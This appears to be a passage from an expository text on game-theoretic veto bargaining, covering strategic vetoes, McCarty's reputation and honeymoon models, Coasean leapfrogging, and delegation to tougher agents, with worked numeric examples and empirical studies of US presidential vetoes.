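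Now suppose the proposer can make a second offer after a rejection, unless bargaining breaks down first. The proposer asks for 1 and plans to come down to 0.5 if the veto holder refuses. If the moderate type accepts 1, it loses 0.4. If it pretends to be extreme and rejects, it loses 0.6 when bargaining breaks down and 0.1 when it doesn't. With a breakdown probability of 0.6, its average loss from pretending is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4. At that probability or higher, the moderate type gains nothing by pretending, so it accepts 1. Only the extreme type rejects, so the proposer then knows which type it faces and offers 0.5.

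The proposer must also prefer this plan to offering 0.5 at the start, which it does when the probability of the extreme type is at most 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the probability of breakdown. With ρ at 0.6, the limit is 0.625, compared with 0.5 in a single round, so a second round makes the proposer bolder. If the probability of the extreme type is 0.55, for example, the proposer offers 0.5 when there is only one round but starts at 1 when there are two. The moderate type then loses 0.4 instead of 0.1. The extreme type loses 0.25 in both cases, so it gains nothing from the concession it wins.

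The moderate type does better when a breakdown is less likely. If the breakdown probability is 0.2, its expected loss from pretending to be extreme is only 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2. It will therefore reject anything more than 0.2 from its ideal point, so the proposer has to lower its proposal to 0.8 to be sure the moderate type will accept. The next table shows the results for several breakdown probabilities, with the probability of the extreme type set at 0.4.

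| Probability of breakdown after a rejection | First offer | Offer after a rejection | Moderate type's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no second round) | 1 | none | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The moderate type accepts the first offer in every row. It gains from the possibility of a second draft only because the proposer must make the first one good enough that pretending isn't worthwhile.

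### Turning down an acceptable draft

With more than two types, some veto holders reject proposals that they prefer to the status quo. Political scientists call this a strategic veto. Suppose the proposer offers 0.8 and then 0.5, as in the last row of the table, and the veto holder's ideal point is 0.5. Veto holders of this type are so rare that the proposer ignores them. The veto holder loses 0.3 if it accepts 0.8. If it rejects 0.8, bargaining breaks down one time in five and it loses 0.5; otherwise it accepts the second offer and loses nothing. Its average loss from rejecting is therefore 0.1.

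The veto holder can decide whether to reject by comparing its gain over the status quo from the current draft, here 0.2, with its gain from the draft it expects next, here 0.5. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.4, so it should reject only if the chance of seeing that better draft is above 40%. Its estimate of that chance should allow for the risk that the proposer comes back without improving its offer.

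Rejecting a proposal is therefore a poor way to get a better one if the proposal is unlikely to come back. Cameron notes that a veto generally kills a minor bill, and suggests that the reason is scarce time on the floor of Congress. Most vetoed bills that return in a new version are among the most consequential, with powerful supporters who keep the issue alive. Likewise, a manager who rejects a plan for new office chairs in the hope of a better one may end up keeping the old chairs.

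In Cameron's model, which has a range of presidential types, the president is more likely to veto important bills than minor ones when the two sides disagree. Congress is also more likely to pass an important bill again, but it concedes less each time, and the president is more likely to veto the new version too. Similarly, in the table, the proposer comes down by 0.5 after a rejection when the risk of breakdown is 0.6, but by only 0.3 when the risk is 0.2.

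A strategic veto has no purpose in the last round because no better draft can follow, so the veto holder with an ideal point of 0.5 would accept 0.8. Congress knows this and asks for more towards the end of a session, but in Cameron's model the increase is too small to keep vetoes as frequent as before. Vetoes of important bills should therefore become rarer just before the deadline. A veto holder that wants a better draft should reject early, and a proposer that can choose its timing has a reason to submit its draft late.

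The theory of blame-game vetoes, by contrast, predicts more vetoes in election years. So the timing of vetoes can help show whether the two sides are bargaining over policy or performing for voters.

### What happened when vetoed bills came back

In *Testing the Models*, a chapter of *Veto Bargaining*, Cameron (2000) compared vetoed bills with the versions that Congress passed afterwards. The legislative histories often recorded concessions, but some were ambiguous, so he also estimated each legislator's preferences from all their recorded votes and compared who voted for the original bill with who voted for its successor. If a bill has moved towards the president, it should gain support among legislators who share his views. The estimates confirmed that concessions were an important part of veto bargaining.

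According to Wikisum's *Cameron*, another unsigned set of student notes, 80% of re-passed bills contained some concession. The person who hosts the notes warns that he cannot vouch for their accuracy, so the figure is best treated as approximate.

Even if the 80% figure is right, it covers only vetoed bills that Congress passed again, and Congress had little reason to try again unless it thought a new version could succeed. A veto holder should therefore expect a better draft less than 80% of the time. If Congress had passed new versions of half of all vetoed bills, for example, only 40% of vetoes would have led to a concession.

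Some of the concessions may also have been meant to win over legislators. Cameron's models predict that Congress will attempt to override the president more often on re-passed bills than on first versions, because a concession to him can also attract the legislators needed for a two-thirds majority. When Congress is counting on an override from the start, it may not concede at all. According to Wikisum, in one of Cameron's models Congress passes the same bill again after a failed override, hoping that the decisive member will be more favourable the second time.

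Cameron also tested the prediction about deadlines, using the months before presidential elections. Nobody had studied this pattern before, so he could not have built the model to fit it. Cameron and McCarty report very substantial support for the model in these tests, though Cameron is not a neutral judge of his own theory.

They also describe a study by Gilmour that gives some reason for doubt. If Congress passes a doomed bill because it has misjudged the president, the veto should come as a surprise. Gilmour checked newspaper coverage and found that reporters had predicted most, but not all, vetoes. He took this as evidence for blame games. Congress might know that a president will reject one bill without knowing what he would accept instead. But in the haggling example, the proposer asks for 1 only because the veto holder might accept it. So Gilmour's finding suggests that Congress did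 not pass many of these bills in order to learn the president's limit.

Cameron's data also end in 1992. Guenther and Kernell note that vetoes have dropped sharply over the past three decades, and so have the opportunities to bargain through successive versions of a bill. His results may therefore describe a kind of bargaining that American presidents now rarely get to do.

### When the next draft is worse

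Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2023) show in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* that rejecting a draft can bring either a more accommodating draft or a harsher one. They quote a message in which President Obama vetoed a bill but promised to sign it if Congress returned it with his concerns addressed. The usual assumption behind such a message is that the next draft will be more accommodating.

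They point out that most earlier models stop after two rounds. The last offer in such a model is final, which automatically gives the proposer some power to commit itself. A proposer that can always make another offer lacks that power, and one might expect this to help the veto holder.

A shop that cannot commit to keeping its prices high faces the same problem. Once the keenest customers have bought at a high price, the shop will want to cut the price for everyone else. Patient customers foresee this and wait, so the shop ends up charging a low price almost from the start. Economists call this the Coase conjecture.

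To apply this to a veto, suppose the extreme type's ideal point is 0.4, as in the running example, and the moderate type's is 0.6. The veto holder has an 80% chance of being the moderate type, both sides are very patient, and the number of rounds is unlimited. The extreme type accepts up to 0.8. The moderate type would accept 1 but prefers 0.8, so if the proposer asks for 1 and the moderate type expects it to come down to 0.8 later, the moderate type waits. The proposer then gets no more than about 0.8 from either type.

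But the proposer can begin with an offer just under 0.2. The extreme type accepts because it loses about 0.2, instead of the 0.4 it would lose under the status quo. For the moderate type, 0.2 and 1 are equally bad because both are 0.4 from its ideal point. It therefore rejects the slightly lower offer, even though it expects the next one to be 1.

After this rejection, the proposer knows it faces the moderate type. This is the situation Primo studied, so the proposer can ask for 1 and never has to accept less. On average it gains 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1, or 0.84, compared with 0.8 if it had waited to be worn down. The moderate type loses 0.4 instead of the 0.2 it would have lost at 0.8, while the extreme type does better than before.

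Ali and colleagues call this leapfrogging, because the proposer jumps over the type it hopes to get the most from and settles with the stricter one first. This is possible because a veto holder with an ideal point in the middle can find a proposal too small as well as too large. A shop could not do the same, because every customer likes a low price, so no price would attract only the reluctant ones.

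The same method works when the veto holder's ideal point could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Suppose the proposer wants to start high, come down gradually, and stop at 0.6. Normally it could not stop there, because the only veto holders still rejecting its offers would be those with ideal points below 0.3, who prefer the status quo to 0.6. The proposer would be tempted to make them a lower offer, and everyone else would wait for it. To avoid this, the proposer first offers to settle at or very near the status quo. Veto holders with ideal points below 0.3 accept, so the proposer has no reason to go below 0.6 later.

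Ali and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a patient proposer can get almost as much in this way as if it could bind itself to its whole series of offers in advance. (Their proof assumes, among other things, that the veto holder's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal point.)

However, the same model can also have an equilibrium in which the proposer starts with a high demand and quickly gives way. A patient veto holder then gets roughly its ideal point, provided that this point lies between the status quo and the proposer's ideal point, and that some possible types of veto holder prefer no change. Ali and colleagues attribute the difference to "norms", meaning what each side expects the other to do. The veto holder gains by refusing if both sides expect a refusal to bring a better draft, but not if they expect the proposer to stand firm after a small first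 offer fails.

Cameron's evidence suggests that when Congress redrafted a vetoed bill, the new version was usually closer to what the president wanted. If about 80% of re-passed bills contained concessions, leapfrogging can explain at most a small share of them. But Congress has few chances to redraft a bill before a session ends, whereas the theory concerns proposers who can make new offers quickly and indefinitely. A veto holder facing such a proposer should be careful about rejecting an unusually modest first draft, because doing so suggests that the veto holder wants a larger change.

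A committee that holds the veto can avoid revealing more than it needs to by keeping its members' votes secret. Ali and colleagues show that their results also hold for a committee that decides by simple majority, provided the proposer learns only whether its proposal passed. If the committee also publishes how each member voted, the proposer may learn more about the deciding member from each rejection.

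### What private preferences are worth

A proposer that is unsure what will pass can also offer a menu of options. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* works out which menu is best for the proposer. Salespeople and search committees offer explicit menus. A bill that authorises spending up to a certain sum is also a menu, because the executive can choose any lower figure.

For example, suppose the veto holder's ideal point could be anywhere from 0 to 1, with a likelihood that is highest at 0 and falls in a straight line to zero at 1. If the proposer can offer only one option, its best choice is 2/3. A veto holder with an ideal point below 1/3 rejects this, which happens about 56% of the time, and the proposer's average gain is about 0.30. If the proposer instead lets the veto holder choose anything from 0 to 1, the veto holder picks its own ideal point and never uses the veto, and the proposer's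 average gain rises to about 0.33.

The veto holder in the running example would choose 0.4 from this menu and lose nothing. If the proposer had known the veto holder's ideal point, it would have offered 0.8, and the veto holder would have lost 0.4. Keeping its preferences private therefore helps this veto holder as much as a public pledge with a penalty of 0.4, and it carries no risk of breakdown.

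The full menu is best for the proposer if the veto holder's possible ideal points become less likely the closer they are to the proposer's. If they become more likely, a proposer whose loss equals the distance from its ideal point does best to offer only 1. In many intermediate cases, the best menu runs from some minimum up to 1. A veto holder that wants less than this minimum must choose between the minimum and the status quo.

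A proposer that dislikes risk offers a wider menu, because it is more anxious to avoid a veto. A proposer offers a narrower menu if it thinks the veto holder's views are probably close to its own. By contrast, a manager who delegates to an expert usually gives more freedom to one with similar aims, because the point is to use what the expert knows. A proposer offers options only to avoid a veto, so a veto holder that seems easy to please gets fewer of them, even if the proposer has misjudged it.

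## Building a reputation across many decisions

A veto holder that rejects a draft in the hope of a better one needs the proposer to revise it and try again. But many veto holders deal with the same proposer on one matter after another. A rejection can then help the veto holder on later matters even if the rejected proposal never returns, because it changes what the proposer believes the veto holder will accept. Unlike a public pledge, this tactic needs no announcement and no audience to punish backing down.

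### Two issues in turn

McCarty modelled the tactic in *Presidential reputation and the veto* (1997). The proposer makes one offer on a first issue. If the veto holder rejects it, the status quo stays on that issue for good. The proposer then makes one offer on a second, separate issue. The only link between the two is that the veto holder has the same ideal point on both. (According to Cameron and McCarty, many of the predictions still hold if its preferences on the two issues are merely highly correlated.)

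We reuse the extreme type (ideal point 0.25) and the moderate type (0.6) from the haggling example, with q = 0 and c = 1 on both issues. The proposer thinks there is a 20% chance it faces the extreme type, and neither side discounts the future.

The second issue works like a single round of bargaining, so the proposer offers 0.5 if it thinks the veto holder is more likely than not to be the extreme type, and 1 otherwise. Being taken for the extreme type therefore leaves the moderate type 0.3 better off on this issue.

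On the first issue, a moderate type that accepts anything above 0.5 gives itself away, because the extreme type would have refused.

| Moderate type's choice on the first issue | Loss on the first issue | Offer on the second issue | Loss on the second issue | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Accepts 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Rejects and passes for extreme | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

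If the proposer opened with 1, the moderate type would gain by rejecting it and posing as extreme. It gains nothing by rejecting 0.9, so it accepts. The extreme type rejects 0.9, so the proposer learns that it faces the extreme type and offers 0.5 on the second issue.

The proposer does better by first offering 0.9 than by first offering 0.5. With 0.9, it gains 0.72 on average from the first issue and 0.9 from the second, for a total of 1.62. With 0.5, it would learn nothing because both types would accept, so it would gain 0.5 and then 0.8, for a total of 1.3.

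If the proposer opened with 1 and every moderate type accepted, a rejection would prove that the veto holder was extreme, so each moderate type would want to reject. If they all rejected, the proposer would learn nothing from a rejection, and the moderate types would be worse off for rejecting. In equilibrium a quarter of moderate types reject, so after a rejection the proposer thinks the two types are equally likely. The proposer's average gain from opening with 1 is then 1.4, so 0.9 is the best opening offer.

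The moderate type therefore gets 0.9 on the first issue and 1 on the second. McCarty calls the early period of accommodation a "honeymoon". It ends because the veto holder's acceptance reveals its type, and because no later issue remains where a tougher reputation could help. The moderate type gains 0.1 from the honeymoon without rejecting anything. The extreme type gains nothing, because it loses 0.25 on each issue, as it would under the status quo.

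The honeymoon depends on disagreement between the proposer and the veto holder. If the proposer's ideal point were 0.5, both types of veto holder would accept it, and there would be no reason to pose as extreme. So Cameron and McCarty expect little or no honeymoon when the same party controls Congress and the presidency.

### Which issue comes first

The result changes if one issue matters more than the other. The next table varies how much the second issue matters to both sides, relative to the first. The last column compares the moderate type's total loss with its loss if the proposer offered 1 on both issues.

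| Importance of the second issue | First offer | Moderate type's response | Moderate type's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 1 | Accepts | 0 |
| The same | 0.9 | Accepts | 0.1 |
| Twice as much | 0.6 | Accepts | 0.4 |
| Three times as much | 1 | Rejects one time in four | 0 |

When the second issue matters less than the first, it isn't worth vetoing a deal on the first to get a better one on the second. A proposer that controls the agenda can therefore weaken this tactic by bringing its most important request first. The veto holder would prefer to start with a smaller one.

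But the first issue can also be too small for a rejection to be convincing, because a moderate veto holder could easily reject a trivial request too. In the last row, the moderate type would reject even its own ideal point if that made the proposer think it was extreme. No first offer can prevent this, so the proposer asks for 1 and doesn't take a rejection as proof that the veto holder is extreme. After a rejection, the proposer lowers its request to 0.5 on the second issue only about two times in nine, which is just enough to compensate a moderate type for the deal it gave up.

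### Do presidents get a honeymoon?

McCarty tested the prediction with presidential support scores, which are the percentage of roll-call votes decided as the president wanted, among those on which he took a position. If bills move away from his preferences, he should oppose more of the bills that pass, and his score should fall. Cameron and McCarty report that scores declined over time under divided government but not under unified government, as the model predicts.

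Dominguez (2002), in *The President's Honeymoon with Congress*, found a similar pattern in votes from 1961 to 2001. He compared the first hundred days of new presidencies with the same months of other years, leaving out votes on appointments.

| Control of the chamber | Average score, new presidents | Average score, other years |
|---|---|---|
| President's own party | 89 | 86 |
| Opposing party | 83 | 52 |

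The 31-point difference in opposition chambers rests on only three new presidents. Richard Nixon won every vote on which he took a position in his first hundred days. Ronald Reagan took a position on only two votes in the Democratic House and won both. George H. W. Bush, who faced Democrats in both chambers, scored 59, not far above the average for other years.

Dominguez also checked other explanations. New presidents took positions on a larger share of votes in the first hundred days than later in the year, so they did not get high scores by avoiding difficult votes. Their average approval rating also changed little, from 62% in the first hundred days to 61% in the second and 58% in the third, while their support scores fell from 86 to 79 to 70.

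These checks do not rule out that opponents defer to someone who has just won an election. Such deference would also produce early cooperation, mostly in chambers that the other party controls, so a decline in cooperation over time is consistent with both explanations. Unlike deference, the reputation model predicts that offers should harden after the president accepts something a tougher president would have refused, and soften after he rejects it.

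Support scores also measure the content of bills only indirectly. McCarty and Poole (1995), in *Veto Power and Legislation*, tried to measure it directly for 1961 to 1986. They used presidents' announced positions on roll-call votes to place presidents on the same liberal-conservative scale as legislators and bills. They then tested whether the squared distance between the president and each successful proposal in Congress grew with his months in office.

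The statistical model divides proposals into those where the president's preferences force a concession and those where the proposer can largely ignore him. In the first group, the squared distance grew by 0.0049 a month, with a standard error of 0.0012. Over a four-year term that adds up to about 0.24, roughly a quarter of the average squared distance for all proposals. There was no trend in the second group.

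McCarty and Poole call these results "somewhat mixed". They are arguably better than that, because a proposer that gets its way regardless has nothing to concede at the start. However, only 156 of the 5,090 proposals were more likely than not to belong to the honeymoon group. The sample also includes amendments that the president could not have vetoed separately.

The two-issue example suggests another reason a honeymoon may be hard to find. Across both types, the average distance between the proposal and the veto holder's ideal point is 0.37 on each issue, because offers get worse for the moderate type and better for the extreme type, and the changes cancel out. Among accepted proposals, the distance rises from 0.3 on the first issue to 0.37 on the second. A study that averages over all proposals could therefore miss the effect even if every proposer behaved as McCarty's does.

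### The chain-store paradox

Reinhard Selten showed in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978) that a reputation is not obviously worth more when there are many decisions ahead. He imagined a chain with shops in 20 towns. One town at a time, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival opens one, the chain can either start a price war, which hurts both, or share the market. The chain does best if the rival stays out.

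In the last town, the chain has no other rivals left to frighten, so it will share the market. The rival in the nineteenth town knows that nothing the chain does there can affect the twentieth, so it enters too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every rival enters and the chain never fights, even though a price war in the first town seems a good way to frighten the other 19 rivals. Selten found the logic sound but did not believe a real chain would behave this way.

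Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, offered an answer in 1982. Suppose the rivals think there is a small chance that the chain prefers price wars. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight in the early towns, because sharing the market would prove that it is ordinary. Rivals who expect this stay out. The ordinary chain begins to give in only near the end, when few towns remain. A veto holder in a long series of decisions can exploit the same kind of doubt by rejecting early offers that it would have accepted if there were only one decision.

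### How many rejections it takes

*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) shows that a patient player can lose only a limited amount while building a reputation. The player faces a series of opponents who know what happened before but care only about their own turn. If these opponents give any positive probability to the player being bound to the strategy it would most like to commit to, a patient enough player gets nearly as much on average as if it really were bound. Manea's lecture slides, *Reputation*, contrast this with the case where opponents rule out that possibility. Patience then guarantees very little, because many outcomes are possible, including poor ones.

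We can see where the limit comes from in the running example, where the veto holder's ideal point is 0.4 and it would accept up to 0.8. It now faces a series of proposers, who each make one proposal. They think there is a 1% chance it is bound to reject everything above 0.4, and they know it would never accept more than 0.8.

A proposer can get 0.4 for certain. It will ask for more only if it thinks rejection is at most 50% likely, because even a 50% chance of 0.8 is worth only 0.4. A bound veto holder is certain to reject such an offer, so by Bayes' rule each rejection at least doubles the probability that the veto holder is bound. Six rejections raise that probability from 1% to at least 64%, and from then on no proposer asks for more than 0.4.

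Over 100 proposals, the veto holder loses at most 0.4 on each of six, or 2.4 in all. If it had accepted 0.8 every time, it would have lost 40. The number of rejections needed grows slowly with the proposers' initial scepticism. If they had started with a probability of one in a thousand, nine rejections would have been enough.

However, Levine and Fudenberg warn that the result needs modifying when the players do not move simultaneously, because opponents may never see how the player would have responded to a move they did not try. A veto holder may therefore look tougher than it wants to. Suppose preparing a proposal takes effort, and earlier rejections have persuaded proposers that the veto holder will refuse any change. They stop making proposals, so the veto holder can never show that it would accept 0.4.

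Reputations may also fade. *Reputation Effects* (Mailath 2007) discusses a result by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson that reputations are temporary when opponents see past behaviour only imperfectly. A veto holder that is bluffing will sometimes be tempted to accept a good offer and hope that nobody notices, and over a long enough period opponents will recognise the bluff from its record.

### When the proposer is patient too

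A proposer that will make another offer later has its own reason to be firm, because it can use what it learns from a rejection. In the two-issue example, suppose the proposer thinks there is a 60% chance, instead of 20%, that the veto holder is the extreme type. If a different proposer handled each issue, both would offer 0.5, and the moderate type would lose 0.1 each time. A single proposer handling both would open with 0.9 to find out which type it faced. The moderate type would accept, then face an offer of 1, and lose 0.7 in total instead of 0.2.

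Klaus Schmidt (1993) extended the reputation result to opponents who also care about the future, but under two conditions. The player building the reputation must be much more patient than its opponent, and the strategy it wants to be known for must leave the opponent with no more than the opponent could have secured anyway.

The second condition is a problem for veto holders because a proposer can always secure the status quo. In the running example, a reputation for rejecting everything above 0.4 leaves the proposer with 0.4, which the proposer prefers to the status quo, so Schmidt's result does not apply. The result does apply to a veto holder that wants no change, but that veto holder can get what it wants by using its veto. A reputation may still help against a patient proposer, as McCarty's model shows, but there is no general guarantee.

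The proposer may also have a reputation for stubbornness. In *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), Abreu and Gul studied bargaining in which each side might be stubborn, meaning that it never accepts less than its opening demand. An ordinary negotiator can pretend to be stubborn, so the two may hold out against each other until one gives in.

Suppose two sides are dividing 100 and both demand 60. Either can end the dispute by accepting 40. If a settlement loses value to each side at 10% a month, and each side starts with a 5% chance of being stubborn, the dispute can last up to about 15 months. Each side ends up with 40 on average, so delay wastes a fifth of the sum.

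If one side's chance of being stubborn is 20% instead, the other side gives in immediately three times in four. The side that seems more stubborn then averages 55, while the other still averages 40. A veto holder should therefore compare its record with the proposer's before trying to build a reputation. A proposer that has never revised a draft under pressure may have more to gain from holding out than the veto holder does.

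### Visible records in the laboratory

*The nature of human altruism* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) reports an experiment in which participants played a series of ultimatum games, each time with someone new. Proposers could see the responder's past decisions in one condition but not in the other. About four in five responders raised the lowest offer they would accept when proposers could see their record, which suggests that people readily understand the value of a reputation for refusing low offers.

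Even in the condition without records, responders rejected some low offers, as they usually do in this game. This probably makes a tough reputation easier to build, because proposers have good reason to think some responders really would refuse.

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested Abreu and Gul's model by adding computer players that stuck to a fixed demand. Human players imitated these demands, as the theory predicts, but they made aggressive demands more often and their disputes lasted longer than it predicts. This suggests that negotiators who plan to look tough for a while and then settle risk demanding too much and holding out too long.

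### What to reject, and what to record

The best proposals to reject are close to the veto holder's true limit and clearly beyond the limit it wants to be known for. In the running example, rejecting 0.8 leaves the veto holder no worse off, because it loses 0.4 either way, while rejecting 0.5 leaves it 0.3 worse off. Both rejections support a reputation for a limit of 0.4 equally well, so a veto holder that wants that reputation should hope to face the larger demand first. It should also promptly accept anything at or below 0.4, so that it doesn't seem to oppose all change.

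The proposer has to understand why the veto holder said no. Suppose the moderate type in the two-issue example also turns down 30% of proposals for unrelated reasons, such as a hiring freeze. A single rejection then raises the probability of the extreme type only from 20% to about 45%, and the proposer still offers 1 on the next issue. A second rejection would raise it to about 74%. A veto holder needs fewer rejections if its record shows not only how many proposals it refused but also the terms of each, the term it found unacceptable and, ideally, a similar proposal it accepted without that term.

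A veto holder should also consider who else will judge it by its record. Buisseret (2013), in *A Political Economy of the Separation of Electoral Origin*, models voters who judge a veto holder on its ability and never learn whether a policy it rejected would have worked. This tempts a less able veto holder to reject sound policies in order to look discerning. Buisseret quotes Walter Bagehot's remark about legislators that "they are first if they vanquish; they are auxiliaries if they support".

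A veto holder that rejects policies just to seem selective can lose a lot. In Buisseret's model, able proposers always submit sound policies and the others do so half the time, so if half of all proposers are able, three-quarters of policies are sound. Suppose a sound policy is worth 1 and an unsound one −1. A veto holder that cannot tell them apart would get 0.5 on average by approving everything, but only 0.25 by rejecting half at random. An organisation that wants its veto holder to build a reputation with proposers should therefore not reward it for the number of rejections.

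### How a reputation ends

One acceptance can undo a long record of rejections. The extreme type never accepts 0.9 when the status quo is 0, so a veto holder that accepts it even once cannot be that type. A quiet exception for a friendly proposer is therefore dangerous if others may hear of it.

Accepting an offer does not always harm a veto holder's reputation. If the status quo falls to −0.4, even the extreme type would accept 0.9, so accepting it reveals nothing about the veto holder's type. This holds only if the proposer and any later proposers know that the status quo had fallen, so a veto holder that accepts unusual terms in an emergency should record the emergency alongside the decision.

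The value of a reputation also depends on how many decisions remain. Suppose the moderate type in the two-issue example may leave office before the second issue arises. The proposer makes no concession on the first issue unless the chance of a second issue is above two-thirds. Below that, the moderate type would accept a proposal of 1 on the first issue, because the benefit of looking extreme is too uncertain to justify losing the deal. Primo's finding that term limits hardly matter therefore applies only when the proposer already knows the veto holder's limit.

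At the last decision, a veto holder's existing reputation can still bring a better offer, but the veto holder has no reason to add to it, just as there is no reason for a strategic veto in the last round of haggling. Proposers who suspect a bluff will therefore test it late in the term. A committee whose members leave at different times has no last decision, so it is harder to test in this way, provided that new members keep to the limit their predecessors established.

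## Handing the veto to a tougher agent

A veto holder that makes only one decision has no chance to build a reputation, and it may have no audience to punish it for breaking a pledge. It can still hand the decision to a delegate who would actually reject a mediocre offer.

Schelling saw two ways an agent can strengthen a bargainer. The agent may carry instructions that it cannot change, as when a board authorises its buyer to pay $16,000 for a house and cannot legally meet again for several months. A messenger has the same advantage if nobody can reach the sender before the offer expires. Alternatively, the agent may have incentives of its own. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a motorist settling a claim out of court, because the company has to carry out such threats to protect its reputation in later cases.

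In the running example (q = 0, p = 0.4, c = 1), the veto holder could order its delegate to reject anything above 0.4. If the order can't be changed, it works like an unbreakable pledge, and the veto holder can choose the threshold in the same way. Or the veto holder could appoint someone who would reject anything above 0.4 without being told to, which requires a new calculation.

### Whom to appoint

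Suppose the delegate has an ideal point d and decides alone. It accepts anything up to 2d − q, just as the veto holder would accept anything up to 2p − q. A proposer that wants more than this will offer exactly 2d − q. The veto holder would like that offer to equal its own ideal point, so it sets 2d − q = p, which gives

d = (p + q)/2.

The best delegate is therefore halfway between the veto holder and the status quo. In the running example, d is 0.2. This delegate loses 0.2 under either the status quo or an outcome of 0.4, so it accepts 0.4 and nothing higher.

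| Delegate's ideal point | Highest offer it accepts | Veto holder's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (same as the veto holder) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

A tougher delegate is one whose ideal point is closer to the status quo than the veto holder's, and who therefore has less to lose from a rejection. A delegate who wants more change than the veto holder will accept proposals further from the status quo, however aggressive their manner. A delegate with an ideal point of 0.5, for instance, would accept the proposer's favourite outcome of 1. An enthusiast for a project is therefore usually the wrong person to hold the veto over it.

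A delegate can also be too tough. A delegate with an ideal point of 0.1 would reject the outcome the veto holder wants, and one with an ideal point of 0 would block all change. Any error in judging the delegate's ideal point moves the offer by twice as much, so an error of 0.05 moves it by 0.1.

A veto holder that fears the proposer will walk away can set a looser threshold a by appointing a delegate at (a + q)/2. For example, when the proposer's minimum was unknown, the best threshold was 0.5, which requires a delegate at 0.25.

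The veto holder can set some thresholds only by giving the delegate instructions. With q = 0, c = 0.5 and p = 0.7, the veto holder would like to hold out for 0.7. But anyone who prefers 0.7 to the status quo also prefers 0.5 to it, so no delegate with preferences of this kind would accept 0.7 but reject the proposer's offer of 0.5. A delegate instructed to reject anything below 0.7 would get 0.7, because the proposer would lose 0.2 at that outcome but 0.5 under the status quo.

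Delegating to a tougher agent works better than making a pledge when a proposal has many parts. A pledge about price alone left the proposer free to cut quality. A delegate who cares about quality as much as the veto holder does is already at its limit at a price of 0.4, so it would reject any cut in quality unless the price improved too.

But a delegate who cares only about price may accept a good price for something of such poor quality that the veto holder would have been much better off with no deal. A veto holder that makes its own decisions can always keep the status quo, so in the running example it never has to lose more than 0.4.

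The simplest safeguard is probably to require both signatures. The delegate would still stop the price at 0.4, and the veto holder could reject a contract the delegate had misjudged. This works only if the veto holder cannot approve a proposal the delegate has rejected.

### What the proposer can see

The proposer will offer 0.4 only if it believes the delegate would reject more. It may be able to learn the delegate's preferences from past votes or speeches, but the delegate's instructions and pay are usually private.

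Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a contract that the other side cannot see can bind anyone. He argued that it cannot if everyone knows that some contract would solve the usual problems of supervising an agent, and that the agent values income and effort in the same way as its employer. As Koçkesen and Ok (2002) explain in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, a game then has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes with hidden delegation as without it. (In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own plan.)

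A veto holder can still gain under this result, because some Nash equilibria depend on threats that the veto holder itself would not carry out. Suppose the proposer plans to offer 0.4 and the veto holder plans to reject anything higher. Neither can gain by changing its own plan, so this is a Nash equilibrium even without a delegate. We normally dismiss it because a veto holder offered 0.7 would accept. A delegate under orders to reject 0.7 would carry out the threat, which makes this outcome plausible if the proposer believes that the orders exist.

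Koçkesen and Ok illustrate this with a small game. A low offer gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, a high offer gives the proposer $1 and the responder $5, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. If the responder played for itself, it would accept a low offer. It can instead hire a delegate under one of two contracts. A tough contract pays the delegate for rejecting a low offer or accepting a high one, while a weak contract pays the delegate for accepting either offer.

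A proposer that can see a tough contract makes the high offer. If it can see only that there is a delegate, it has to guess whether the contract is tough. The high offer brings it $1 for certain, while the low offer brings $5 if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough, so it makes the high offer only if it thinks the contract is at least 80% likely to be tough. In the running example, the threshold for offering 0.4 is 50%, the same as for a pledge that might not bind.

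If the proposer assumes that any delegate is weak, the responder has no reason to hire one, so the proposer never sees evidence against the assumption. Koçkesen and Ok think the assumption is unreasonable, because hiring a delegate costs money and a weak delegate only does what the responder would have done anyway. A proposer who meets a delegate should therefore infer that the contract is tough, if the total cost of hiring is less than the $4 the responder stands to gain.

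The other side can infer much less about the delegate's instructions if the veto holder had some other reason to delegate. Koçkesen and Ok's model excludes two such reasons, because the delegate has no special knowledge and making decisions takes no effort. If a director delegates all purchases because she is busy, a supplier learns little about the purchasing manager's instructions. She would send a clearer signal by appointing someone just for this negotiation.

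Fershtman and Kalai (1997) also found in *Unobserved Delegation* that hidden delegation can help. In their analysis, the benefit depends on whether the delegate receives instructions or incentives, whether the situation may repeat, and how likely the other side is to observe the arrangement.

In the running example, even a modest chance that the proposer sees the delegate's orders matters. Suppose that chance is 25%, and the proposer offers 0.75 when it does not see them. If the veto holder orders the delegate to accept anything up to 0.75, the outcome is 0.75 either way and the veto holder loses 0.35. If it orders the delegate to reject anything above 0.4, it loses nothing when the proposer sees the order and 0.4 when the proposer does not, for an average loss of 0.3. The veto holder therefore prefers the tough order, and a proposer that works this out cannot count on the delegate accepting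 0.75. The same reasoning applies to any offer above 0.7.

Claiming to have a tough delegate may achieve little. In the ultimatum game of *Lying about Delegation* (2015), the proposer could let a third party divide the money, or could divide it personally and claim that the third party had done so. The responder could not check, and proposers often made the false claim. A veto holder could similarly invent a strict board. If the board is real, the veto holder should show the proposer the rule that limits the veto holder's authority.

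### Calling the delegate back

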